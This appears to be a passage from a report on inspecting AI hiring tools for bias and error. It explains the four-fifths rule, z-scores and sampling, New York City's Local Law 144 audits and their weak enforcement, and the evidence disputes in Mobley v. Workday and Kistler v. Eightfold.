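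An unapproved change to a threshold can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose the system record contains an approval for a threshold of 65 and no later approval, but the decision records show 65 until 14 May and 70 afterwards. The file of an applicant who scored 67 in June is consistent, since it shows a threshold of 70 and a rejection. An inspector will find the problem only if she compares the dates in all the records with the approvals. She can then list everyone who scored from 65 to 69 after 14 May.

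Dates and version numbers also help locate a software fault. In the shift manager's case, version 2.8 of the extraction software misread 80 of 2,400 applications, or 3.3%. If the same search finds no such errors in applications that version 2.7 processed, the update is the likely cause.

### Counting everyone who entered a stage

The inspector may be the deployer's own analyst, a hired auditor or an authority that can demand logs. She first chooses a stage at which people either go forward or drop out, such as the software's score or the recruiter's shortlist. Checking only who got the job can miss an unfair early stage that a later one happened to balance. The US Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test along the way.

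She then counts everyone who entered the stage, including people whose files the software could not read, people who withdrew and people who asked for a human to assess them. The total should match an independent count, such as the number of forms submitted. She removes planted test applications and duplicates under a rule she writes down before she sees any results.

Next she matches each decision number to the person's group, which the deployer should store separately, and calculates each group's selection rate. If the rates differ, she looks for the cause.

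### The size of a gap and the role of chance

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the tool advances 180 from group A and 120 from group B. The selection rates are 18% and 12%, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.67. Under the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to advance 144 people from group B to reach 0.8.

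The ratio measures the size of the gap. To judge whether chance could have produced it, an inspector can calculate a *z-score*, which divides the gap by the amount that such gaps typically vary by chance:

combined rate = 300 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15

typical variation = √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.016

z = (0.18 − 0.12) ÷ 0.016 ≈ 3.8

If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about 1 in 6,000 comparisons. Analysts usually start to doubt that a gap is due to chance at a z-score of about 2.

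With 100 applicants in each group and the same rates, 18 and 12 people advance. The ratio is still 0.67, but z is only about 1.2, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in four. This result does not show that the tool treats the groups equally, because even if its true rates were 18% and 12%, a comparison of this size would reach a z-score of 2 only about one time in five. The inspector needs more records, perhaps from several vacancies.

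Small groups make the four-fifths rule unreliable too. A tool that gave every applicant a 15% chance of advancing, regardless of group, would produce a ratio below 0.8 in about half of all comparisons between two groups of 100. With 1,000 in each group, that would happen about 4% of the time.

Very large groups cause the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group and rates of 18% and 17.4%, z is about 3.5 and the ratio is 0.97, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the gap is small. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a gap that violates the rule may not count if it is based on few people.

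The four-fifths rule also works badly when the adverse outcome is rare. If exam software flags 2% of one group and 4% of another for suspected cheating, the unflagged shares are 98% and 96%. Their ratio is 0.98, which passes the rule, even though the software flags the second group twice as often. For such software, an inspector should compare the flag rates instead.

Neither the ratio nor the z-score explains why a gap exists or settles whether it is unlawful.

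### Looking for the cause

The same totals of 180 and 120 can have quite different causes. Here are two ways they might break down:

| Records split by | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring tool 5.3 | 75 of 500 (15%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| Scoring tool 5.4 | 105 of 500 (21%) | 45 of 500 (9%) |
| | | |
| Warehouse vacancy | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Office vacancy | 60 of 600 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

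When the inspector splits the decisions by version, the gap appears only with version 5.4. She can compare the part-scores under each version and run the older applications through the newer one. If the vacancies changed at the same time as the version, she has to separate the effects of the two changes.

Within each vacancy, the tool advanced the same share of both groups. The whole gap comes from which jobs people applied for, so the inspector should ask who saw which advertisement and whether the office vacancy needed such a high threshold. If the records had not included the vacancy, she might have blamed the tool. She can only split the records so far before the groups become too small to compare.

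If she traces the gap to a criterion that deducts points for career breaks, the employer has to explain why the job requires an unbroken career. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. New York State has taken a similar approach. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes liability for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless the employer has specific evidence that the tool is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory practice would do.

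The remedy is to change or drop the criterion for everyone. An American employer cannot lower the threshold only for group B, because federal law has prohibited different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin since 1991.

### Why 300 clean records suggest an error rate below 1%

Comparing groups will not reveal an error that affects all of them equally. To find one, an inspector draws records at random and compares each original file with what the software extracted.

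Suppose she reads 300 records and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all records were wrong, each one she drew would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance of all 300 being correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An error rate of 1% or more is therefore hard to reconcile with her result. The earlier rule of thumb, three divided by the number of clean records, comes from this calculation. If she finds one mistake, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

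An error rate just under 1% still means almost 2,000 mistakes among 200,000 applications. The Massachusetts fault affected 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and a random sample of 300 would have had about a 57% chance of missing all of them.

The limit also applies only to the collection as a whole. If the 300 records are spread evenly over ten software versions, she has read 30 from each, and any one version could still have an error rate of up to about 10%. It is better to draw a separate sample for each version and for unusual file types, such as two-column CVs.

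The calculation also assumes that she notices every mistake she sees. The recruiters in the earlier example caught 12 of 50 planted errors. If she caught errors at the same rate, finding none in 300 records would be equivalent to finding none in about 72 records checked perfectly, and the upper limit on the error rate would be about 4%.

### When nobody recorded the groups

The group comparisons all require knowing who belongs to which group, and the deployer often does not. PYMNTS' *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many employers do not track applicants' race and gender. Disability data is harder to collect because US employers generally may not ask about disability before making an offer, except on voluntary monitoring forms. In the EU, an employer needs a specific legal ground to hold data on health or ethnicity. Age is easier to determine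 when the application form asks for a date of birth.

The most direct method is to ask applicants their ethnicity, sex and disabilities, which they know better than any software does. Some will decline, and they may differ from the rest. Suppose the employer asks only after the decision, and all 120 successful applicants in group B answer but 400 of the 880 rejected do not. Group B's success rate would then appear to be 120 of 600, or 20%, which is higher than group A's. The employer should ask when people apply, and explain that recruiters will not see the answers.

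When people haven't stated their group, software can guess ethnicity from a surname and postcode, or sex from a first name. For old records this may be the only method left. But wrong guesses tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with 180 successful members in A and 120 in B, and the software mislabels a quarter of each group regardless of outcome. The people labelled A would then include 165 successes (135 from A and 30 from B), and those labelled B would include 135 (90 from B and 45 from A). The apparent ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio is 0.67. Inference also assigns a sensitive label to someone without asking, a practice the ICO found among UK recruitment vendors.

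A trusted third party, such as a university or a statistics office, can hold the group data instead. The deployer sends it decision numbers and outcomes and gets back only the rates. Recruiters cannot look up an applicant's group, and applicants may answer more freely. The third party still has to obtain the data, however, and its tables can identify people. If the only disabled applicant was rejected, a selection rate of 0% identifies her, so the third party should withhold figures for very small groups.

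For most deployers, the best choice is to ask voluntary questions when people apply and to have a third party hold the answers where the cost is reasonable. Inference is acceptable as a rough check on older records if the inspector tests its accuracy and reports the result beside the ratio.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require group comparisons for commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using a covered tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

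The employer, not the vendor, must publish the audit's date, the source of its data, each group's numbers, rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group was unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool and the qualifications it assesses at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can also find out what types of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

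The auditor compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. The comparison does not include age or disability, so an audit would not have examined the tutoring company's age limits. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action on the results, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

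The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one be covered. The rule also excludes software that only converts a CV from a PDF. That step went wrong in both invented cases, and an error there can still affect the audited scores.

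For a tool that scores candidates, the rule has the auditor compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates, not the share that passes the employer's threshold. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 candidates, their scores form bell curves of the same width, and 550 candidates in A and 450 in B score above the median. The employer publishes the ratio of those shares, 0.82. If the employer's threshold admits 15% of all candidates, about 180 from A and 120 from B pass, a ratio of 0.67.

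The rule also lets employers pool their data if each contributes its own. Suppose the employer that advanced 180 and 120 pools its data with nine others that each had 1,000 applicants per group and advanced 150 from each. The pooled totals are 1,530 and 1,470 out of 10,000 applicants per group, and the ratio rises to 0.96.

Audit practitioners and researchers have found other gaps. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identified problems with data requirements, demographic coverage, impact ratios and data reliability through their work at the auditing firm Eticas. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let an employer leave out some periods of historical data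 if it discloses the choice.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

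The employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring their duties, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops and warehouses well.

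The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study by some of the same researchers, auditors said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took its report down before the study began, and an archived copy contained ratios below 0.8. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because publishing them could help an applicant sue. Even if every employer published faithfully, the median measure and pooled data would push ratios towards 1.

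Employers left out 20% of the ratios because the rule lets an auditor exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. The exclusion avoids meaningless ratios based on a handful of people, but the smallest groups may never appear in an audit, however long the tool is in use.

A larger search a year later found more reports but not many more employers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not yet enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

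### How the city enforced the law

People can report an employer through *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP's web page on the law. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

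The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first claim is weak because, although the department had received few complaints, its hotline was losing most of the test calls, and it had reviewed only companies that had published something. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, consult the technology office, and use interviews, demonstrations and system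 documents in its reviews. It declined to investigate why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine is emphasising enforcement of existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The analytics division could do the comparisons described above, but only if it asks employers for the records as well as the published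 summaries.

### Why a published ratio cannot be checked

A ratio depends on choices that a reader cannot see from the ratio alone. In the earlier example with 180 and 120 successes, if the software could not read the files of 50 people in group A and 300 in group B, and the employer counts only applications that received a score, the rates become 180 of 950 (18.9%) and 120 of 700 (17.1%). The ratio is then 0.90 instead of 0.67. The employer could also have changed the ratio by dropping a difficult month, counting people twice if they applied twice, or mixing two versions of the tool.

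Publishing the counts helps readers find errors, such as one in the city's own worked example. Its table by ethnicity lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, and gives a ratio of 0.97. Its table by ethnicity and sex lists only 395, of whom the tool selected 172, which would make the ratio about 0.84. The 13 additional applicants cannot account for 32 additional selections. The example is invented, but in a real audit only the applications themselves could settle which table was right.

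An inspector who wants to verify a ratio needs one row for each application, with the decision number, stage, time, deployment identifier, score, threshold, outcome and the person's group. She does not need names. She should check the rows against the codes that the employer lodged with an outside party. Publishing the file would expose applicants, so access has to be confidential.

### People who never entered the log

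Decision records begin with an application, so even complete ones contain nothing about a qualified person who never saw the advertisement, gave up on a form that did not work with her screen reader, or decided not to apply after reading that software would assess her. Wright and colleagues cite research in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers, so the wording of a notice can change who applies before any tool runs.

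Local Law 144 has the same gap. Its audit and notice requirements do not apply when an employer uses software to search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates for a specific post. The AI picks at Jobindex that gave women 0.70 of men's chance came from this kind of search. An employer that wants to inspect such searches should log whom the software searched, whom it suggested and whom the recruiter contacted.

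### A good ratio for a poor tool

A tool that advanced applicants at random would be useless, but it would have a ratio close to 1 in any large audit. Consumer Reports mentions a journalist who answered an AI interview tool's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the tool made that mistake equally often for everyone, a bias audit would not reveal it.

According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors who carried out some of these bias audits have argued that they are not full evaluations of the tools. An applicant who sees "independent bias audit" on an employer's website could easily take it as evidence that the tool works. The employer also chooses the auditor. The law bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but a firm that wants repeat business still has a reason to avoid awkward findings.

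The audits are still useful despite this risk. A ratio of 0.67 in a large sample is a good reason to investigate, and an employer that never calculates the ratio may never learn of the gap. Some employers run such tests through their lawyers to keep the results confidential, which raises questions of privilege in a lawsuit. The law can encourage testing without treating it as proof that a system is fair. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut's civil-rights commission may weigh an employer's anti-bias testing, but that the testing does not automatically protect the employer. An employer that publishes a ratio should also publish the error rate in a random sample of records and the evidence that high scorers do the job better.

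## Producing the record in a lawsuit

An applicant who cannot get a decision record by asking may still get it through a court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called *discovery*. Each side can also demand evidence from organisations outside the case by sending a *subpoena*, which is legally binding. The best-known test of this for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in February 2023. Nearly four years later, the two sides are still arguing about which applicants the software scored.

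### The claim against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using it and was rejected every time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. That July, she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in his second complaint but let him argue disparate impact.

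Mobley had no records from inside Workday or the employers, only the number of rejections and the times of the rejection emails, some of which arrived outside business hours or within an hour of his application. The judge found that this evidence, together with his allegations about biased training data, made automated rejection plausible, which is all a complaint needs at that stage.

A run of rejections is weak proof of discrimination. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. Someone with that chance on each application would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But someone whose chance was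 2%, for ordinary reasons such as applying for jobs far above their experience, would have a 13% chance of getting none.

Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so he argues that it acted as the employers' agent because they delegated screening to it. The judge found this plausible, but the argument would not cover software that only applies a criterion the employer chose, such as a spreadsheet used to sort applicants by age. Workday's liability could therefore depend on who chose a setting, which the system record should show.

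### Who belongs in the lawsuit

In a *collective action*, people with similar claims can join one lawsuit by opting in. On 16 May 2025 the judge allowed one, provisionally, for the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". That phrase has three parts:

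- Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday replied that it does not recommend anyone. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The judge thought that a "low" could count as a denied recommendation, and told the two sides to work out what else would count. Workday also objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. She answered that widespread alleged discrimination was no reason not to tell people about the case.

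In 2024 Workday had bought HiredScore, whose Spotlight feature rates how well an application fits a vacancy and whose Fetch feature suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday wanted to leave these features out of the case because they were a separate product on a separate platform. On 29 July 2025 the judge included them and told Workday to identify the customers that had enabled them. Workday had until 20 August to propose a timeline for compiling the list. HR Dive first reported that the list itself was due by then, but later corrected its report.

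Workday could tell from its own systems which customers had switched on an AI feature, but applicants could not. The plaintiffs wanted applicants to pick the employers they had applied to from a full list of Workday's customers, but Workday objected that publishing the list would harm it and its customers. The court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) instead required applicants to list the employers they had applied to since 2020. An outside administrator checked their answers against a confidential list of employers that had used the AI features, including common misspellings. People who matched could opt in. The two sides would then ask the employers what result the software had given for each person, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that the software had not recommended them.

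A rejection letter that named the tool and gave a decision number would have made the first two steps unnecessary.

The plaintiffs' lawyers were also slow to gather evidence. They received Workday's customer list on 7 October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas by January 2026, although they had acknowledged that this evidence was central. The judge wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They had also not filed the further arguments that another judge had requested on Workday's bias tests.

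### What Workday had to hand over

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that dispute on 29 May 2026, ruling on three kinds of record. A magistrate judge handles matters such as discovery for the main judge.

The first was Workday's bias tests. In American law, *attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that the tests were facts and computer code, which a company cannot protect by involving a lawyer. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Beeler held that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. She added that mentioning the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet" did not give up the privilege.

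Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains in *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* that Beeler relied on an earlier case for this ruling. In that case, a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyse it were privileged, but the raw data was not. Applicants' scores therefore do not become privileged because a lawyer studied them, and the plaintiffs could run their own tests if they obtained the scores.

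Beeler's second ruling made it difficult to get applicant data from Workday. A party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and Workday stores its customers' applicant data. But its contracts make the customers the owners and restrict disclosure. The contracts let Workday disclose data under a court order, but a customer can go to court to prevent the disclosure. Beeler held that Workday did not control the data because it had no legal right to obtain it on demand. A year earlier, Judge Lin had relied on the same court-order exception when she thought that Workday could probably get the data needed to notify applicants.

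The rulings leave the plaintiffs to ask the employers for the data, but some employers had already responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. The plaintiffs had conceded in their subpoenas that they did not need applicants' names, so coded records would be enough.

CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that the contract language that protected the vendor leaves its customers to answer the subpoenas, so employers need a right to their own scoring data. The regular exports described under vendor contracts would give them that data.

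Third, Workday had to produce the workforce filings it makes as an employer, because it uses its own tools to hire. Beeler thought they were relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities. One of them, the EEO-1 report, counts employees by sex, race or ethnicity, and type of job. It does not include age or rejected applicants, so it is of little use for the age claim. Judge Lin upheld Beeler's decision on 24 June 2026.

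Privilege over such tests has limits. *AI Governance* (Favro) contrasts the ruling with two cases in which courts refused to protect AI-related material because lawyers had little or no part in creating it. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that cites good test results in its court defense may have to disclose the data behind them. Outside court, Workday can still refer to its tests. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", a claim that applicants have no way to check.

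### The arguments before the March hearing

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify a class action, whose members are included unless they opt out. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Judge Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. Until she rules, the points below are Workday's arguments, not findings.

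Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. That does not show that the features weren't used on them, but the plaintiffs have to prove that the features were used, and the proof is in records that the employers own.

It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery did not include it. The people who joined know their own ages, but a selection-rate test also needs the ages of the other applicants, including those under 40. In 2025 Judge Lin suggested graduation year as a substitute. Workday has said that some plaintiffs left signs of their age off their applications, and older applicants who expect bias have a reason to do so. A comparison based on graduation years could therefore miss many of the older applicants it is meant to identify.

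Workday also compares employers that switched on the features with employers that did not. In their written statements, the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says the outcomes were the same. But most applications fail whoever screens them. If the software halved an older applicant's chance of an interview from 8% to 4%, failures would rise only from 92% to 96%, and statements like these would hardly show it. A useful comparison would need interview rates for similar jobs and applicants at both groups of employers.

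Finally, Workday argues that the features are not one practice, because two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute.

Most of these disputes concern facts that a complete decision record, linked to its system record, would contain:

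| Dispute | Field that would settle it | Whom it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI assess this person? | Whether a tool was used, and which version | Applicants it assessed; Workday, against everyone else |
| Did it decline to recommend them? | Output and threshold | Applicants with low scores; Workday, against those rated "strong" |
| Did a person make the decision? | Human action, with times and documents opened | The applicant if nobody looked; the employer if a recruiter read the CV |
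| Whose criterion was it? | Settings, and who approved them | Workday if the employer set the rule; the applicant's case against Workday if it came from the model |
| Did older people do worse? | Age, stored apart from the application | Applicants if there is a gap; Workday and the employers if not |
| Could this person have got the job? | Original CV and the job's requirements | Qualified applicants seeking damages; the defendant, against unqualified ones |

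The last field affects damages more than membership in the group. Judge Lin held that applicants can seek an order stopping the practice without showing they were qualified, because the alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still matter to a claim for damages.

### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

In another case, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. Eightfold's software rates how well a candidate fits a job on a scale from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs argue that the ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that governs credit files and background checks. If that argument succeeds, applicants would not need a lawsuit to see their scores.

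Under the act, a *consumer report* is information from a consumer reporting agency about matters such as a person's character or personal characteristics, for use in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. A *consumer reporting agency* is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee or through a cooperative, to supply reports to others.

If the act applied, employers would have to tell applicants about the report in a separate document and get their written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, an employer would have to send the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights. If the applicant disputed a fact, the agency would have to reinvestigate for free, usually within 30 days. People could sue, and for a wilful breach each could recover $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss.

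The shift manager applicant would have received the copy before the rejection, and she could have corrected the mistake then if the copy included the "2 years". She might not get the score by asking the agency for her file, because the act lets agencies withhold "risk scores" and other predictors from people who request their files.

The main legal question is whether Eightfold is an agency supplying reports or a company whose software employers use to evaluate their own applicants. The plaintiffs allege that it draws on data about more than a billion people from sources such as professional networking sites, which would make it more like a background-check firm. Eightfold says that it does not scrape social media and uses data that candidates share or customers provide. Even if that is correct, the plaintiffs could point to the word "evaluates" in the act's definition of an agency. The Consumer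 Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the act, published guidance in 2024 that supported a broad reading of the definition, but withdrew it in May 2025.

These remain allegations unless a court accepts them. Employers that use such ratings should check the docket of *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* for rulings since the complaint, because possible damages grow with the number of applicants. At $100 per person, a wilful breach affecting 50,000 people would cost at least $5 million.

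### The duty to keep evidence

In US federal courts, an organisation must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A deployer carries out this duty with the legal hold described earlier.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic records. A court asks whether the party should have kept the record, whether it lost the record because it failed to take reasonable steps, and whether other evidence can replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order whatever is needed to repair the harm. It can impose the harshest penalties only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. In that case, it can tell the jury to presume that the lost record was unfavourable to that party, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party.

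Suppose an employer's software deletes extracted CV data after 180 days. A rejected applicant's lawyer writes to the employer on day 100, and the employer keeps the CV but forgets to turn off the deletion. The vendor has retired the extraction software, so nobody can recreate the data. A court could let the applicant tell the jury about the deletion and stop the employer from arguing that the software read her CV correctly. If a manager had deleted the data on purpose after reading the letter, the employer could lose the case without a trial on the merits.

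The requirement of intent dates from 2015. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an earlier sex discrimination case, the judge told the jury it could infer that deleted emails would have hurt the bank's case, and in 2005 the jury awarded the former employee $29.3 million. An employer that carelessly loses records faces less risk under the current rule.

Breaking a record-keeping law can also weaken a defendant's case. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a man sued a Connecticut school district for discrimination after it turned him down for an art teaching job. The district had destroyed interview notes and the selection committee's ballots. The appeal court held that breaking a federal record-keeping rule could support an inference against the district if the rule existed to protect people like him. Rule 37(e) now limits that reasoning for electronic records. Under the Uniform Guidelines, CDF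 Labor Law notes, failure to keep data on a selection procedure's adverse impact may lead to an inference that the procedure had one.

Destroying records to obstruct a federal agency's investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In the UK, it is an offence to delete personal data to keep it from someone who has requested it and is entitled to it.

None of this recovers records that an employer was free to delete. Under the federal rule, a private employer that rejected someone in October 2020 could discard the file in October 2021, 16 months before Mobley sued. The lawsuit is against Workday rather than the employers, and an organisation outside a case generally has no duty to preserve evidence until it receives a subpoena. Employers may therefore have lawfully deleted some of the earliest applications in the collective.

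### Why an organisation might prefer a thin record

A cautious lawyer could conclude from the Workday case that keeping fewer records is safer. The company's strongest arguments in November depend on what the plaintiffs cannot show. Fuller records could have filled those gaps, and they might also have shown that older applicants did worse. Houston Harbaugh calls the discovery ruling a "roadmap" and advises companies that want their bias tests to be privileged to design them that way from the start.

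Missing records help a vendor most. The plaintiffs have to prove their case against it with data from hundreds of other organisations, and Workday's contracts helped it stay out of the exchange of data. They help an employer less, because it made the decision and has legal duties to keep records of it. An employer without records is also at a disadvantage under the Colorado and EU rules described earlier.

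A thin record also leaves defendants without evidence they could have used. If a recruiter read Mobley's CV and rejected him for lacking a required qualification, her log entry would be the employer's best evidence. Without it, an automated email sent within an hour would suggest that nobody had looked. Workday might also have benefited from records showing that its software never scored most of the 15,000, which would be a far stronger defence than arguing that nobody has proved it did.

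An employer will usually do better in a lawsuit with a full record of individual decisions than without one, unless its tool discriminates. In that case the record can hurt the employer badly, and self-interest won't lead it to keep one. The law therefore has to require the record, as California's does.

Bias tests are a harder choice because few laws require employers to run them and the results may be bad. If an employer tests only through its lawyers, the results stay private, but it can't use the good ones in its defence without risking disclosure of the rest. California's civil-rights rules make evidence of testing relevant to a discrimination claim, so an employer there gives up relevant evidence by keeping its tests private. A deployer can run selection-rate tests as routine business, accept that a court may see them, and record what it changed in response. It can then ask its lawyers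 for separate, confidential advice about a particular problem. An unfavourable test followed by a prompt correction is awkward evidence, but a series of unfavourable tests with no response is much worse, so testing is risky for an employer that does not intend to act on the results.
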